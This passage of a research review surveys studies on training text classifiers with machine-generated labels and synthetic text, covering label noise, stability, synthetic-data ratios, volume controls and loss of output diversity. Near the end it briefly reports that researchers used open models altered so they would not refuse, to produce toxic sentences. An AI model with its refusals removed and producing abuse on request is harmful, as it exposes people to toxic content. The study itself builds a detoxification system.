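| Product descriptions | 96.3 / 96.2 / 95 | 66.1 / 66.6 / 70 | 92.7 / 92.9 / 69 |
| Manifestos | 83.6 / 79.4 / 82 | 66.0 / 41.9 / 50 | 71.5 / 60.6 / 30 |
| Toxic tweets | 91.1 / 75.2 / 89 | 86.9 / 65.2 / 47 | 83.9 / 56.5 / 77 |

Replacing human labels with machine labels barely reduced classifier performance on film reviews but reduced it greatly on manifestos. On manifestos and tweets, macro-F1 fell further than accuracy because both the labelling model and the classifier did badly on the rarer categories. Any systematic error in the labels carries over to the classifier, as in the theory's error decomposition.

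Predictions were also unstable across runs. With labels from the 7B model, fewer than a third of the manifesto texts received the same prediction in all five runs, although accuracy varied by only about a point. Two teams could therefore use the same labels and report nearly the same accuracy, yet disagree about many individual texts. A larger labelling model did not reliably improve stability, which was worse on manifestos with the 7B model than with the 3B one.

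Lu and Smith tried two remedies with the 7B model. For the first, they used human labels for the texts on which the model was least certain, judging by the probabilities it gave each category. This barely improved accuracy, and on the toxic tweets it lowered the share of stable predictions from 77% to 56%. For the second, they prompted the model several times per text, with different examples each time, and used a human label whenever its answers conflicted. Accuracy rose to 95.1% on products, 81.6% on manifestos and 89.2% on tweets, which recovers between two thirds and five sixths of the loss. Lu and Smith write that neither remedy makes the runs more stable, but with the second, stability matched or nearly matched that of human labels on every task except the tweets.

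These labelling models were small even when Lu and Smith used them. Kurniawan, Okamoto and colleagues (2026) got better labels from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model in *LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification*. They trained four BERT-type models, each already pre-trained on security text, to decide whether a tweet describes a concrete security threat, and ran every condition five times. When each source supplied 1,497 labels, human labels gave F1 scores 2.9 to 3.3 points higher than Llama's. When Llama labelled 11,451 tweets, the gap shrank to between 1.1 and 2.3 points. Most of the remaining loss was in precision, while recall barely changed or rose. Choosing the labelling model and labelling all the tweets cost less than 70 cents in total.

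Two features of the test could have biased this result in opposite directions. Kurniawan and colleagues discarded the 103 tweets, out of 2,000, on which their two annotators disagreed. Machine labels would probably have done worst on those tweets, so discarding them may have favoured the machine labels. The same annotators labelled both the human training set and the test set, which may have favoured the human labels, because a classifier trained on them could learn the annotators' habits as well as the task.

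*The Promises and Pitfalls of LLM Annotations in Dataset Labeling* (Horych, Mandl and colleagues, 2025) includes a test without this advantage. Horych and colleagues built a classifier for lexical bias, meaning slanted word choice, in news sentences. To label each sentence, they combined the votes of three open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, which produced a balanced collection of 48,330 sentences. They trained RoBERTa on about 34,000 of these and compared it with RoBERTa trained on about 3,000 sentences labelled by experts. They tested both classifiers on two expert-labelled collections: BABE, the source of the human training set, and BASIL, which was new to both classifiers. Their main measure was the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), the correlation between predictions and true labels, which is 1 for a perfect classifier and about 0 for guessing.

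| Training labels | BABE precision | BABE recall | BABE F1 | BABE MCC | BASIL MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 human | 0.916 | 0.772 | 0.838 | 0.678 | 0.174 |
| 34,000 machine | 0.875 | 0.814 | 0.843 | 0.662 | 0.205 |
| 3,000 machine | 0.829 | 0.859 | 0.844 | 0.638 | 0.201 |

The human-trained classifier has the highest MCC on BABE but the lowest F1, because F1 does not count the unbiased sentences that a classifier correctly leaves unflagged. On BASIL, both machine-trained versions did better than the human-trained one, though all three did poorly. Part of the human-trained classifier's lead in MCC on BABE may therefore come from being tested on the same dataset that supplied its training labels.

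Horych and colleagues also tested the classifiers on edited sentences. When they inserted loaded words into neutral sentences, the large machine-trained classifier changed its label to "biased" 66% of the time, compared with 41% for the human-trained one. But irrelevant changes also affected the machine-trained classifier more. When they swapped one minority or religious group for another, which should make no difference, its label stayed the same in 85% of cases, compared with 90% for the human-trained classifier.

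This experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the labels, because the machine-labelled sentences also came from a different set of news articles. Each classifier was trained only once, so a gap of 0.016 in MCC could be chance. The method also relied on human work, since Horych and colleagues chose the three labelling models by testing candidates on the human-labelled BABE training set and took the prompt examples from it.

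Three studies help show when machine labels are good enough to train a classifier. *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026) tests a model on accounting rules. Training on 4,930 text pairs that three language models agreed on gave results statistically indistinguishable from training on 1,616 human-labelled pairs. On regulations absent from training, the model trained on machine labels scored up to 16 points higher, but the test had only 25 such regulations, so the lead amounts to about four of them. In *Auto-Features* (2026), a small model learned to recognise car features in adverts from labels supplied by Google's Gemini. Its F1 on human-labelled adverts was 55.2%, compared with 70.2% for Gemini's own labels. About a third of the disagreements that the researchers checked were due to mistakes in the human labels, so both scores are probably too low. *MultiSoc-4D* (2026) uses labels from Anthropic's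 Claude for Bengali social media posts. On one of its tasks, a classifier reached 93% accuracy against human labels but an F1 of only 0.48, because it missed the rarer categories. Neither of the last two studies compares its classifier with one trained on human labels, but both suggest that a capable labelling model does not guarantee a good classifier.

Results on public benchmarks may also overstate the accuracy of the labelling models, because the models may have been trained on the test texts. *Self-Train, Then Buy* (2026) checked three hate-speech benchmarks against the public pre-training data of the OLMo models and found between 34% and 60% of the test texts there, in whole or in part. The size of the advantage is unclear, because a model trained on a text was not necessarily trained on its label. The models would not have this advantage when labelling a company's private messages.

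### Rare categories and specialist knowledge

Generated text is most attractive when real positive examples are hard to find. In *Synthetically generated text for supervised text analysis*, Halterman (2025) trained a classifier for populist statements without hand-labelled training examples. GPT-3.5 generated 5,357 populist sentences and 36,509 others, in 22 languages. On 450 hand-labelled English statements from real party manifestos, the classifier reached 87% accuracy and a macro-F1 of 0.76. The synthetic sentences cost about $2, while Halterman estimated that using a commercial model to classify all 1.1 million sentences in the manifesto collection would cost about $5,500.

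Halterman had no human-trained populism classifier to compare it with, so he ran a replacement test on ten common policy topics from the same collection. A classifier trained on 1,136 synthetic statements did almost as well on each topic as one trained on the same number of real statements. This fits the pattern in Li and colleagues' results, since a statement's policy topic is usually clearer than whether it is populist or funny.

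Another of Halterman's experiments separates the quality of the text from the quality of the labels. He trained a model to find the names of weapons in tweets about the war in Ukraine, which is a slightly different task from classification. He labelled both the real and the synthetic tweets by hand, so any difference in performance came from the text. With the generator's ordinary settings, it took 300 synthetic tweets to match the performance from 200 real ones. Halterman then tried 56 combinations of the settings that control how the generator chooses words, and kept the one whose tweets a classifier was worst at telling apart from real ones. With those settings, 200 synthetic tweets were enough.

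*MisSynth* (Poliakov and Shvai, 2025) used OpenAI's GPT-5 to generate training data for classifying fallacies in arguments that misuse scientific papers. There were nine types of fallacy. For each of a small set of real arguments, Poliakov and Shvai gave GPT-5 the false claim, the real fallacies behind it and relevant passages from the misused paper, and had it write new fallacies. They used these to fine-tune language models with 4 to 24 billion parameters. Fine-tuning raised the macro-F1 of Llama 2 13B from 0.218 to 0.681, and that of the best model, Mistral Small 3.2, from 0.553 to 0.718. GPT-4 had scored 0.649 without fine-tuning.

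Llama 2 got worse at detecting one type of fallacy, false equivalence, where its F1 fell from 0.614 to 0.479. False equivalence was the second most common type in the test, with 85 of 454 cases. F1 for the most common type, the fallacy of exclusion, rose from 0.110 to 0.954. An average over categories can hide the loss on false equivalence, and that loss would matter to anyone who mainly needed to catch this fallacy.

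The baseline in *MisSynth* was the same model without fine-tuning, so the large gains do not show that GPT-5's examples are as good as human ones. Poliakov and Shvai had 96 human-labelled examples but used them only to monitor training and to guide the generator. To test whether the content of the synthetic examples mattered, they kept the labels and replaced the arguments with filler text. Training on these examples lowered another model's F1 from 0.550 to 0.512, while training on the same number of unaltered synthetic examples raised it to 0.622. The choice of generator also mattered. With the larger final data set, that model scored 0.705 on examples from GPT-5, 0.690 on those from the smaller o4-mini and 0.621 on those from o3. Each generator produced only one data set, so some of these differences may be luck.

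### Whether the gap remains with newer generators

*Better as Generators Than Classifiers* (Pecher, Cegin and colleagues, 2026) compared equal amounts of human and synthetic training data in 11 languages, including English, Welsh and Telugu. The tasks were to identify the sentiment of a text, the general topic of a sentence and the purpose of a request to a voice assistant. Llama-3 70B generated the synthetic texts from ten real examples, and Pecher and colleagues repeated each experiment 20 times. With up to about 100 training examples, a fine-tuned classifier did equally well when trained on either kind of data. Beyond that, only additional human data improved the classifier. With 400 examples, the gap in accuracy reached 5 points in English and German and 10 points in the languages with less text available. Training on synthetic data also more often produced classifiers no better than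 chance, which resembles the instability that Lu and Smith found with machine labels.

The gap depends on the language as well as on the task's subjectivity. A generator can work well for a task in English but poorly for the same task in a language it handles less well. Pecher and colleagues did not prompt for variety, so a better procedure might have delayed the point at which synthetic data stopped helping.

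They also tested sarcasm in English, where classifiers trained on human data scored up to 4 points of macro-F1 higher than those trained on generated data. This is weak evidence of progress over Li and colleagues' result, where BERT lost 26 points on sarcastic headlines even when the generation prompt included real examples. This experiment used different texts and much smaller training sets. Adding more human examples also hardly improved the classifier, and a small gap means less when the classifier learns the task poorly from either kind of data.

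*A Controlled Synthetic Benchmark for Educational Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (Aperstein, 2026) reports a larger gap. The classifier had to identify which aspects of a course a student's comment mentions and how the student feels about each. Training on synthetic comments alone recovered only about 52% of the performance of a model trained on real comments. This task involves judgement, but it also requires several labels per comment, and Aperstein found that generated labels often did not fit the text.

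The gap between real and synthetic training data has therefore persisted with generators newer than GPT-3.5, but its size on subjective tasks with the best current generators is unknown. None of these studies repeats Li and colleagues' ten tasks with a 2026 frontier model. A replication should include test texts from a second source, to show whether a classifier can recognise humour in general or is only familiar with one collection of jokes.

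### Replacing data and adding data

Few teams have to choose between all-real and all-synthetic data. A team with 1,000 labelled messages will keep them and needs to know whether adding generated ones would help, which replacement experiments cannot show. If a generator only reworded every real example, its output might match the real data in a replacement test but add almost nothing when combined with it. A classifier trained only on generated examples of one rare kind of scam would perform terribly, but those examples could be very useful to a team whose collection lacked that kind.

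Comparing equal numbers of examples also leaves out their cost. Human labels worked better than the same number of machine labels in Kurniawan and colleagues' experiment, but a team with no annotators and a dollar to spend could still get most of the performance with machine labels. A team that already has plenty of checked examples would save little by using machine labels.

Halterman studied newspaper reports on police during the 2002 violence in the Indian state of Gujarat. The categories included arrests, killings and failures to act, and only 0.45% of sentences described arrests. Halterman wrote a few headlines for each type of event and had GPT-2, a model from 2019, turn them into about 1,600 stories. He then compared the stories with the real articles on a plot that places similar texts close together. He found that the generated stories included nothing about party politics or a disputed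 temple site, so he added prompts for both.

A classifier trained only on synthetic stories did worse than one trained on real and synthetic stories together. Adding synthetic stories to between 100 and 500 hand-labelled examples gave a higher F1 than 1,000 hand-labelled examples alone, but adding them to 1,000 hand-labelled examples helped only slightly. Similarly, Aperstein's synthetic comments recovered only half of the performance when used alone, but training on them first and then on real comments matched or slightly beat training on real comments only.

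## Experiments that mix real and generated examples

Experiments that combine real and synthetic data follow one of two designs. In augmentation, researchers keep all their real examples and add synthetic ones. In a fixed-total experiment, they keep the training set the same size and replace real examples with synthetic ones.

Suppose a team has 1,000 labelled messages. An augmentation experiment would compare training on these alone with training on the same messages plus 4,000 generated ones, which shows whether generating text is worthwhile. A fixed-total experiment would compare 5,000 real messages with the same mix of 1,000 real and 4,000 generated ones, which measures how much the team would gain by paying people to collect and label 4,000 more. A classifier trained on the mix could easily do better than one trained on the 1,000 real messages but worse than one trained on 5,000 real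 messages.

Augmentation enlarges the training set, which also means more updates to the model. If the classifier improves, it is unclear whether the content of the generated texts helped or only the extra training did.

### A patent study with a volume control

Yousefiramandi and Cooney (2026), in *When Does Synthetic Patent Data Help?*, separated these two causes. They used patents on technology for people with disabilities. Each patent can have several of 64 labels, of which six are broad, such as hearing, and 58 are narrow, such as cochlear implants. They drew training sets of 165, 781, 1,409 and 9,566 real patents. In the smallest set, 58 of the 64 labels had only two or three examples.

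Six open language models with 3.8 to 12 billion parameters generated the synthetic data in two ways. In full synthesis, each prompt contained a set of labels and three real patents, and the model wrote a new text in one of four formats: a patent, a list of questions and answers, a structured summary or a comparison with other inventions. With 165 real patents, this produced 22,000 to 28,000 texts per model. In paraphrase, each model reworded every real patent up to three times, which produced only about 400 texts. A seventh set-up reused one of the models with prompt examples that differed from one another as much as possible. Yousefiramandi and Cooney trained each classifier three times per condition and tested it on 2,051 real patents.

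The main measure was micro F1, which pools the true positives, false positives and false negatives of all 64 labels before calculating one F1 score. Common labels therefore dominate it, whereas macro F1 gives every label equal weight. The table shows micro F1 for BERT-for-Patents, a BERT model pre-trained on patents, and for ModernBERT, a 2024 successor to BERT. The columns for synthetic data give the best result across all generators and methods.

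| Real patents | BERT-for-Patents, real only | BERT-for-Patents, synthetic added | ModernBERT, real only | ModernBERT, synthetic added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 165 | 0.120 | 0.702 | 0.314 | 0.622 |
| 781 | 0.239 | 0.763 | 0.546 | 0.734 |
| 1,409 | 0.637 | 0.793 | 0.678 | 0.770 |
| 9,566 | 0.876 | 0.883 | 0.862 | 0.872 |

Yousefiramandi and Cooney also ran a volume control, drawing repeatedly from the same 165 patents until the training set had about 22,600 entries, as many as the augmented set. BERT-for-Patents then scored 0.678. Repetition without any new text therefore accounts for 96% of the rise from 0.120 to 0.702 seen with synthetic data.

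The number of adjustments probably explains why. With batches of 16, one pass through 165 patents takes 11 adjustments, and training ended after at most ten passes, or 110 adjustments. One pass through 22,600 entries takes more than 1,400. The baseline classifier had barely begun to learn when training ended, so almost anything that prolonged training would have helped.

The remaining lead of 0.024 is uncertain, because it comes from the best of seven set-ups and individual runs varied by almost as much. The average for full synthesis across all seven was 0.673, slightly below repetition. On macro-F1, however, all seven synthetic sets beat repetition, scoring between 0.435 and 0.475 against 0.423. The generated text probably helped with the rare labels, which have little influence on micro F1.

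Repetition helped ModernBERT much less, raising its score only from 0.314 to 0.354, while synthetic data raised it to 0.622. Most of the gain from synthetic data therefore seems to come from the generated text. The exact size of the gain is uncertain, because ModernBERT's scores depended heavily on the number format used. In one test, switching to a more precise format raised the score from 0.029 to 0.417. Even so, the two classifiers responded so differently to repetition that controlling for the amount of data on one cannot show how much of the gain on another comes from the generated text.

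### Studies without the control

Without a volume control, an augmentation study cannot show how much of its gain came from the synthetic text. Yousefiramandi and Cooney ran this control only with 165 patents, so the same limitation applies to other parts of their patent study. With 781 patents, five runs of BERT-for-Patents on real data alone scored 0.018, 0.529, 0.000, 0.532 and 0.115. Some of those runs failed to train, so part of the large gain at that level comes from preventing such failures. Yousefiramandi and Cooney also tested ModernBERT on scientific abstracts with 336 labels, again without the control. Synthetic data raised micro F1 by 0.187 with 652 real abstracts and by 0.041 with 1,630.

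The same doubt applies to an earlier study, *Data Generation Using Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Li, Bonatti and colleagues, 2024), which used GPT-3.5 to generate 1,000 examples for each of six tasks. Adding these to 100 real examples raised RoBERTa's scores by between 3% and 26%. With 1,000 real examples, only four tasks improved, all by less than 5%. The gains would shrink in this way if generated text fills gaps in a small collection. But extra training could produce the same pattern, since a classifier with 1,000 real examples already gets ten times as many weight updates per pass as one with 100.

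In *The Parrot Dilemma*, Møller, Pera and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by comparing training sets of equal size. For each of ten social-science tasks, they started with a tenth of the human examples, up to 500, then gradually added either more human examples or texts generated by GPT-4 or Llama-2. Human examples generally did as well as synthetic ones or better, especially on tasks with two balanced categories. Synthetic examples did better on two tasks with many categories of unequal size, one of which was sorting tweets into 13 emotions.

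That exception may have another cause. Møller and colleagues repeated examples of the rare categories before generating new texts, so their synthetic additions were balanced across categories, while the human additions kept the natural imbalance. They consider this balancing the most likely reason for the advantage. Testing whether the generated text itself helped would require balancing the human examples by repetition too. *ToxiGAN* (2026), a study of hate-speech detection, includes such a baseline, duplicating real toxic messages to match the number in the augmented set.

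### The best mix of patents within a fixed total

Yousefiramandi and Cooney also kept the total number of entries constant and varied the synthetic share. They had only 165 real patents at this level, so they repeated them to fill the real part. If a quarter of 22,600 entries are real, each patent appears about 34 times.

| Training set | BERT-for-Patents | ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|
| All real, repeated | 0.678 | 0.354 |
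| 20–30% real | 0.704 | 0.519 |
| All synthetic | 0.290 | 0.183 |

Both classifiers did best with 20–30% real data and worst with none. The more precise number format raised ModernBERT's all-synthetic score to 0.274, which is still well below the others. (In their discussion, Yousefiramandi and Cooney write that repeated real patents did worse than purely synthetic data, but their own figures show the reverse.)

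Raising the real share in this experiment adds copies of the same patents and no new ones, so the share acts as a weight. For BERT-for-Patents, including the real patents at all seems to have mattered far more than how often they appeared. In the augmentation experiment, each real patent appeared only once and together they made up less than 1% of the training set, yet the classifier scored 0.702, almost the same as with the best mix. The comparison is rough, because ModernBERT scored 0.519 with its best mix and 0.622 in the augmentation experiment, so the two experiments must have differed in more than the real share.

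Shuffling real and synthetic patents together also worked better than training on the synthetic ones first and the real ones afterwards. This doesn't necessarily contradict Li and Zou's theory that training on synthetic data first removes the error floor, because the theory describes what happens as both sets grow. Here the real stage was five passes through 165 patents, or about 55 updates to the classifier, which is very little training to correct what it had learned from the synthetic patents.

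### Closeness to real text and usefulness

One might expect the synthetic texts that most resemble real patents to be the most useful. To test this, Yousefiramandi and Cooney converted each text into a list of 768 numbers and measured the distance between the real and synthetic sets with maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = average similarity among real texts + average similarity among synthetic texts − 2 × average similarity between real and synthetic texts.

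MMD is zero if the two sets have the same distribution. At each level of real data, the researchers had 14 synthetic sets, one for each combination of the seven set-ups and two methods. They calculated the correlation between a set's MMD and the improvement that set brought.

| Real patents | Correlation between distance and improvement |
|---|---|
| 165 | +0.95 |
| 781 | −0.50 |
| 1,409 | −0.73 |
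| 9,566 | −0.05 |

With 165 real patents, the synthetic sets furthest from real text helped most. With 781 or 1,409, the closest sets helped most. With 9,566, synthetic data made so little difference that its closeness to real text hardly mattered.

The reversal is again mainly due to volume. Paraphrases were much closer to the real patents than fully synthetic texts, with an average MMD of 0.028 compared with 0.071. But with 165 patents, full synthesis supplied 50 to 70 times as many texts. BERT-for-Patents scored zero with the paraphrases from every generator, presumably because it had too little training. The correlation of +0.95 therefore mostly reflects the difference between large and small sets. At the next two levels, both methods supplied enough text, and being closer to the real patents became an advantage.

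The amount of data may not fully explain the differences in scores. Among the seven fully synthetic sets at the lowest level, those further from the real patents tended to give BERT-for-Patents higher scores. The furthest, which also gave the highest score, came from the set-up with deliberately dissimilar prompt examples. This suggests that more varied examples can help even if they are less realistic, but seven sets are too few to establish it.

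Similarity to real text is therefore a poor basis for choosing between synthetic sets of different sizes. Quality ratings were not much better. When three large language models rated about 16,000 of the synthetic texts, a generator's average rating correlated at only 0.24 with the classifier's score.

### A few human examples in a mostly synthetic set

Ashok and May (2024), in *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, compared purely synthetic training sets with nearly synthetic ones. Four of their eight data sets are classification tasks, in which a model typically decides whether a passage supports a claim. The other four require it to answer questions about a passage. GPT-3.5 wrote the synthetic claims or questions with their answers from real passages. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on training sets of the same size but with different mixes of human and synthetic examples.

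On all eight data sets, replacing up to 90% of the human examples with synthetic ones reduced performance only slightly, but replacing the last 10% reduced it much more. Ashok and May then tested proportions of synthetic data close to 100%, using 5,000 examples in total, or 500 for one smaller data set. Models trained on 97.5% synthetic data, which leaves 125 human examples in a set of 5,000, did significantly better than those trained on 100%. The pattern also held with GPT-4 as the generator and with Mistral 7B as the fine-tuned model.

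The real examples must do more than dilute the generator's bias to produce such a sharp change. Dilution alone would lower the squared bias by only about 5% when the synthetic share falls from 100% to 97.5%.

Real examples may help by stopping the classifier from relying on a shortcut. Li, Bonatti and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write passages with yes-or-no questions. The wording of the questions often gave the answer away. For example, one asked whether a Mars mission involved "only" one rover when the answer was no. In one set of 1,000 generated questions, they counted 230 with such telltale words, compared with 31 among 1,000 real ones. RoBERTa trained on that set had an F1 of 0.19. Adding 100 real examples raised it to 0.75, and having GPT-3.5 reword the questions as web searches raised it to 0.77. The rewording left most of the telltale words in place, however, so other features of the generated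 questions must also have misled the classifier.

Ashok and May also estimated how many synthetic examples it would take to match a few human ones. They first trained models on purely synthetic sets of increasing size and fitted the curve

score = a₀ + a₁ × log(number of synthetic examples).

They then added 200 human examples to a synthetic set, recorded the new score y*, and calculated exp((y* − a₀)/a₁), the number of synthetic examples at which the curve reaches y*. On WANLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, matching the 200 human examples would take more than 17,000 additional synthetic ones. That is more than 85 for each human example, though Ashok and May put the break-even price ratio at 73. On one question-answering task, the estimate was 200,000 synthetic examples. On every data set, matching the human examples would take at least ten times as many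 synthetic ones.

These estimates are very sensitive to the fitted curve. If each doubling of the synthetic set adds half a point, gaining two points takes 16 times as much data, but if it adds a quarter of a point, the same gain takes 256 times as much. Ashok and May take the estimates as a sign that human data may allow performance that synthetic data alone cannot reach, and they advise against reading the numbers literally. The test examples came from the same collections as the human training examples, which may have favoured the human data.

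### Paraphrasing compared with cheaper edits

In *LLMs vs Established Text Augmentation Techniques for Classification*, Cegin, Simko and Brusilovsky (2025) tested whether generating new examples with large language models is worth the higher cost compared with older methods. They mainly compared paraphrases from GPT-3.5 or Llama-3 8B with contextual word insertion, a cheap method in which software places blanks at random points in a sentence and BERT fills them in. They used six datasets of news, reviews and requests to automated assistants, with between 5 and 100 real examples per label and up to 15 new versions of each. The study involved 267,300 fine-tuning runs.

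Paraphrasing helped most with 5 to 20 real examples per label. When the researchers fine-tuned the whole model, its accuracy at that level was 2% to 11% higher in relative terms in the cases where it led. With 30 or more examples per label, its lead shrank to between 0.5% and 4%, and word insertion led more often.

RoBERTa, usually the most accurate of the three classifiers, benefited least. Across the six collections, paraphrasing was significantly better for a fully fine-tuned RoBERTa in 51 of 380 comparisons and significantly worse in 25, with no significant difference in the other 304. Both methods could choose from the same data volumes, so this comparison is a fairer test of the text than a comparison with real data alone.

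Cegin and colleagues put the cost of generating 15 versions of 100 examples per label at about $5 for paraphrasing and $0.30 for word insertion. A team that needs only one such set could easily afford either. They also found that, with a few dozen examples per label, paraphrasing often did not improve accuracy.

The patent study had similar results. With 781 patents, simple random edits, such as swapping words or substituting synonyms, raised BERT-for-Patents' score to 0.750, close to the 0.763 from the best language-model data. With 165 patents, Yousefiramandi and Cooney also had a language model reword each patent 100 times. BERT-for-Patents then scored 0.673, no better than with plain repetition, but ModernBERT scored 0.505, compared with 0.354 for repetition.

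### When gains recur and why the best ratio varies

Generated examples most often improve a classifier when real examples are scarce, either overall or in one category, and the real ones stay in the training set. There is no agreed threshold for scarcity. Cegin and colleagues found that the advantage of language-model paraphrases was largest with up to about 20 examples per label. *The Synthetic Imputation Approach* (2025), which uses generated texts to enlarge underrepresented categories, puts the threshold for its method at 75 original texts. With at least that many, a classifier trained on the enlarged category performed about as well as one trained on real data. With fewer, it increasingly overfitted, learning peculiarities of the training texts that do not hold elsewhere. Even with 50 originals, adding synthetic texts was better than leaving them out.

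The best synthetic share varies much more widely:

| Study | Task | Best synthetic share |
|---|---|---|
| Yousefiramandi and Cooney | Patents, 64 labels | 70–80% |
| *Augmenting Human-Annotated Training Data* | Students' written answers | About 80% |
| *Synthetic News Generation* | Fake news, tested on real articles | 10% |
| *PSK@EEUCA 2026* | Toxic messages in game chat, six categories | 5% |

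The two highest synthetic shares are similar, but the training sets are very different. In *Augmenting Human-Annotated Training Data with Large Language Model Generation and Distillation* (2025), performance peaked at around 200 synthetic answers, which implies about 50 human-graded ones. Continuing to train on the human-graded answers alone brought no improvement, so extra training alone is unlikely to explain the gain. In the patent study, a similar percentage meant more than 15,000 synthetic texts and many copies of 165 real ones. In the toy model, the best share depends on the generator's bias and on the number of different real examples, which the percentage doesn't show. A share that suits 50 graded answers could therefore be far too high for 5,000.

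The effect of synthetic data also depends on the test set. *Synthetic News Generation for Fake News Classification* (2025) tested training sets with 10% to 90% synthetic data. On a test set that included synthetic articles, F1 rose steadily from 0.529 with no synthetic training data to 0.695 with 90%. On non-synthetic fake news alone, performance dropped sharply as the synthetic share increased, and only the 10% mix matched or slightly beat training without synthetic data.

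The best mix may differ even between two human-written test sets. *Compositional Generalisation for Explainable Hate Speech Detection* (2025) compares a model's explanations of hateful posts after training on different proportions of synthetic data. On an example from the dataset that supplied the real training data, the explanation began to change noticeably at 90% synthetic data and diverged substantially at 100%. On a separate benchmark, the explanations moved closer to the human annotation as the proportion of synthetic data increased. This comparison rests on example outputs, so it is only suggestive.

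The best share of synthetic data reported in some experiments may be due to chance. *PSK@EEUCA 2026* (2026) describes a competition entry that fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on game chat. On the test set, macro-F1 was 0.597 without synthetic data and 0.623 with a 5% share, while the five other shares scored between 0.465 and 0.585. On the validation set, which developers use to choose between versions, the model without synthetic data did best (0.655, compared with 0.627 for the 5% mix), so a team relying on those scores would have used none.

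A team can find a useful ratio of real to generated examples for its own task by training classifiers on several mixes and comparing them on held-out real messages. The comparison should include classifiers trained on real data alone and on real data repeated to match the size of the mixes. The team should also train each version several times, because results can vary more between runs on the same data than between neighbouring ratios.

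## Measurements of lost diversity in generated text

A set of 4,000 generated scam messages may contain many kinds of scam or a single kind reworded thousands of times, and the two sets can differ greatly in how useful they are for training a classifier. Language models tend to produce repetitive sets unless the developer takes steps to prevent this.

### Why a generator returns typical examples

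A language model generates text by repeatedly drawing the next word at random, according to probabilities it has computed. Developers often sharpen these probabilities with a setting called temperature, T, which raises each one to the power 1/T and rescales them to sum to one. If three possible next words have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to 78%, 20% and 2%, so the least likely word is drawn about a fifth as often.

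Training after the pre-training stage narrows the output further. Developers fine-tune the model on example answers and then usually train it to produce answers that people rate highly. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, give the standard formula for the ideal result of that last step:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(r/β),

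where r is the rating an answer earns and β sets how strongly training holds the model to its old behaviour. Suppose raters like a familiar wording slightly better than an unusual one, by one unit of r, and β is 0.5. The odds in favour of the familiar wording then rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4. Skobelev and colleagues cite evidence that raters do prefer typical wording, even between equally correct answers. Collecting more ratings would not remove this effect.

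*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measures the loss of diversity at each stage of post-training for Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Karouzos and colleagues had 13 versions of the model answer each prompt 16 times, across 15 tasks, and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. Fine-tuning on answers from just two other models removed 62% of the original diversity. A version later fine-tuned on answers from more sources was 38% below the original, and training on preferences then removed another 23 percentage points. Both versions ended with little more than a third of the original diversity. Versions that skipped these stages and went straight to reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, kept 93% on average.

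The developer adds to the problem by sending one prompt thousands of times, because every request draws from the same distribution. A kind of scam that the generator writes once in 1,000 attempts will appear about four times in 4,000 messages. In *Large Language Model as Attributed Training Data Generator*, Yu, Zhuang and colleagues (2023) repeatedly asked GPT-3.5 for a New York Times article on the federal budget. The three results they print all begin with Washington, while their real examples cover topics including Detroit's debts and the Postal Service's finances.

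### What the common measures count

The simplest measure of diversity is the type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words. Distinct-n is the same ratio for sequences of n words, so distinct-2 is the number of different two-word sequences (bigrams) divided by the total number of bigrams. Self-BLEU is the average BLEU score of each text against the others. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, measures how many of a text's word sequences also occur in the other texts, so a higher self-BLEU means more repetition.

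Here are two invented sets of three scam messages. The parcel set contains one scam in three wordings:

- Your parcel is held, pay now
- Package delayed until you settle postage
- Courier needs a fee for delivery

The template set contains three scams in one wording:

- Click here to claim your prize
- Click here to release your parcel
- Click here to unlock your account

Each set has 18 words and, counting within messages, 15 bigrams.

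| Measure | Parcel set | Template set |
|---|---|---|
| Type-token ratio | 18/18 = 1.00 | 10/18 = 0.56 |
| Distinct-2 | 15/15 = 1.00 | 11/15 = 0.73 |
| Self-BLEU (words and bigrams) | 0 | 0.52 |

The parcel set gets a perfect score on all three measures, although it would give a classifier examples of only one kind of scam, because the measures count wording rather than meaning. The type-token ratio also ignores word order and falls as a collection grows, because common words keep recurring. Adding a copy of the template set to itself halves its ratio to 0.28. Distinct-n also falls as a collection grows, so comparisons are fair only between equal amounts of text.

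Embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings, address this problem. The average distance between all pairs of texts measures how much a set varies in content, and it would probably rank the template set higher. But an average can hide clusters. If 100 messages are 50 copies each of two very different texts, a distance of 1 apart, the average distance is about 0.5. A hundred different messages, each 0.5 from every other, would score the same.

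Measures of diversity in wording and meaning can move in opposite directions. Karouzos and colleagues found that one fully trained version of Olmo 3 wrote stories with more varied wording but more similar meaning than the pre-trained model did. A normalised count of distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the average embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

Simple prompts for classification data produce text that is less varied than real text, in both its vocabulary and the similarity between texts. Yu and colleagues generated as many news articles as their real collection contained. The generated articles used 20,600 different words, compared with 70,800 in the real ones. For posts from the discussion site Reddit, the average similarity between texts in the same category was 0.82 for generated texts and 0.26 for real ones.

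### Variety and resemblance to real text

None of these measures compares the generated text with real text. A list of random dictionary words would have a high type-token ratio but would be useless for training a spam filter. A training set needs variety among its examples, but it also needs resemblance to real text, with roughly the same forms in roughly the same proportions. Two studies from 2025 show why it helps to distinguish variety from resemblance, although both involved training text generators rather than classifiers.

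Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025), in *So let's replace this phrase with insult...*, trained the model BART to rewrite toxic comments politely, using pairs of toxic and neutral sentences. In the human dataset, both sentences in each pair came from people. For the synthetic datasets, several open models, altered so they would not refuse, turned neutral sentences into toxic ones. Pletenev and colleagues then tested every trained BART model on the same human-written comments, with a joint score for removing toxicity, preserving meaning and writing fluently.

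| Source of the toxic sentences | Joint score |
|---|---|
| People | 0.481 |
| Generated from neutral comments in the same collection | 0.428 to 0.459 |
| Generated from negative film reviews | 0.322 to 0.362 |

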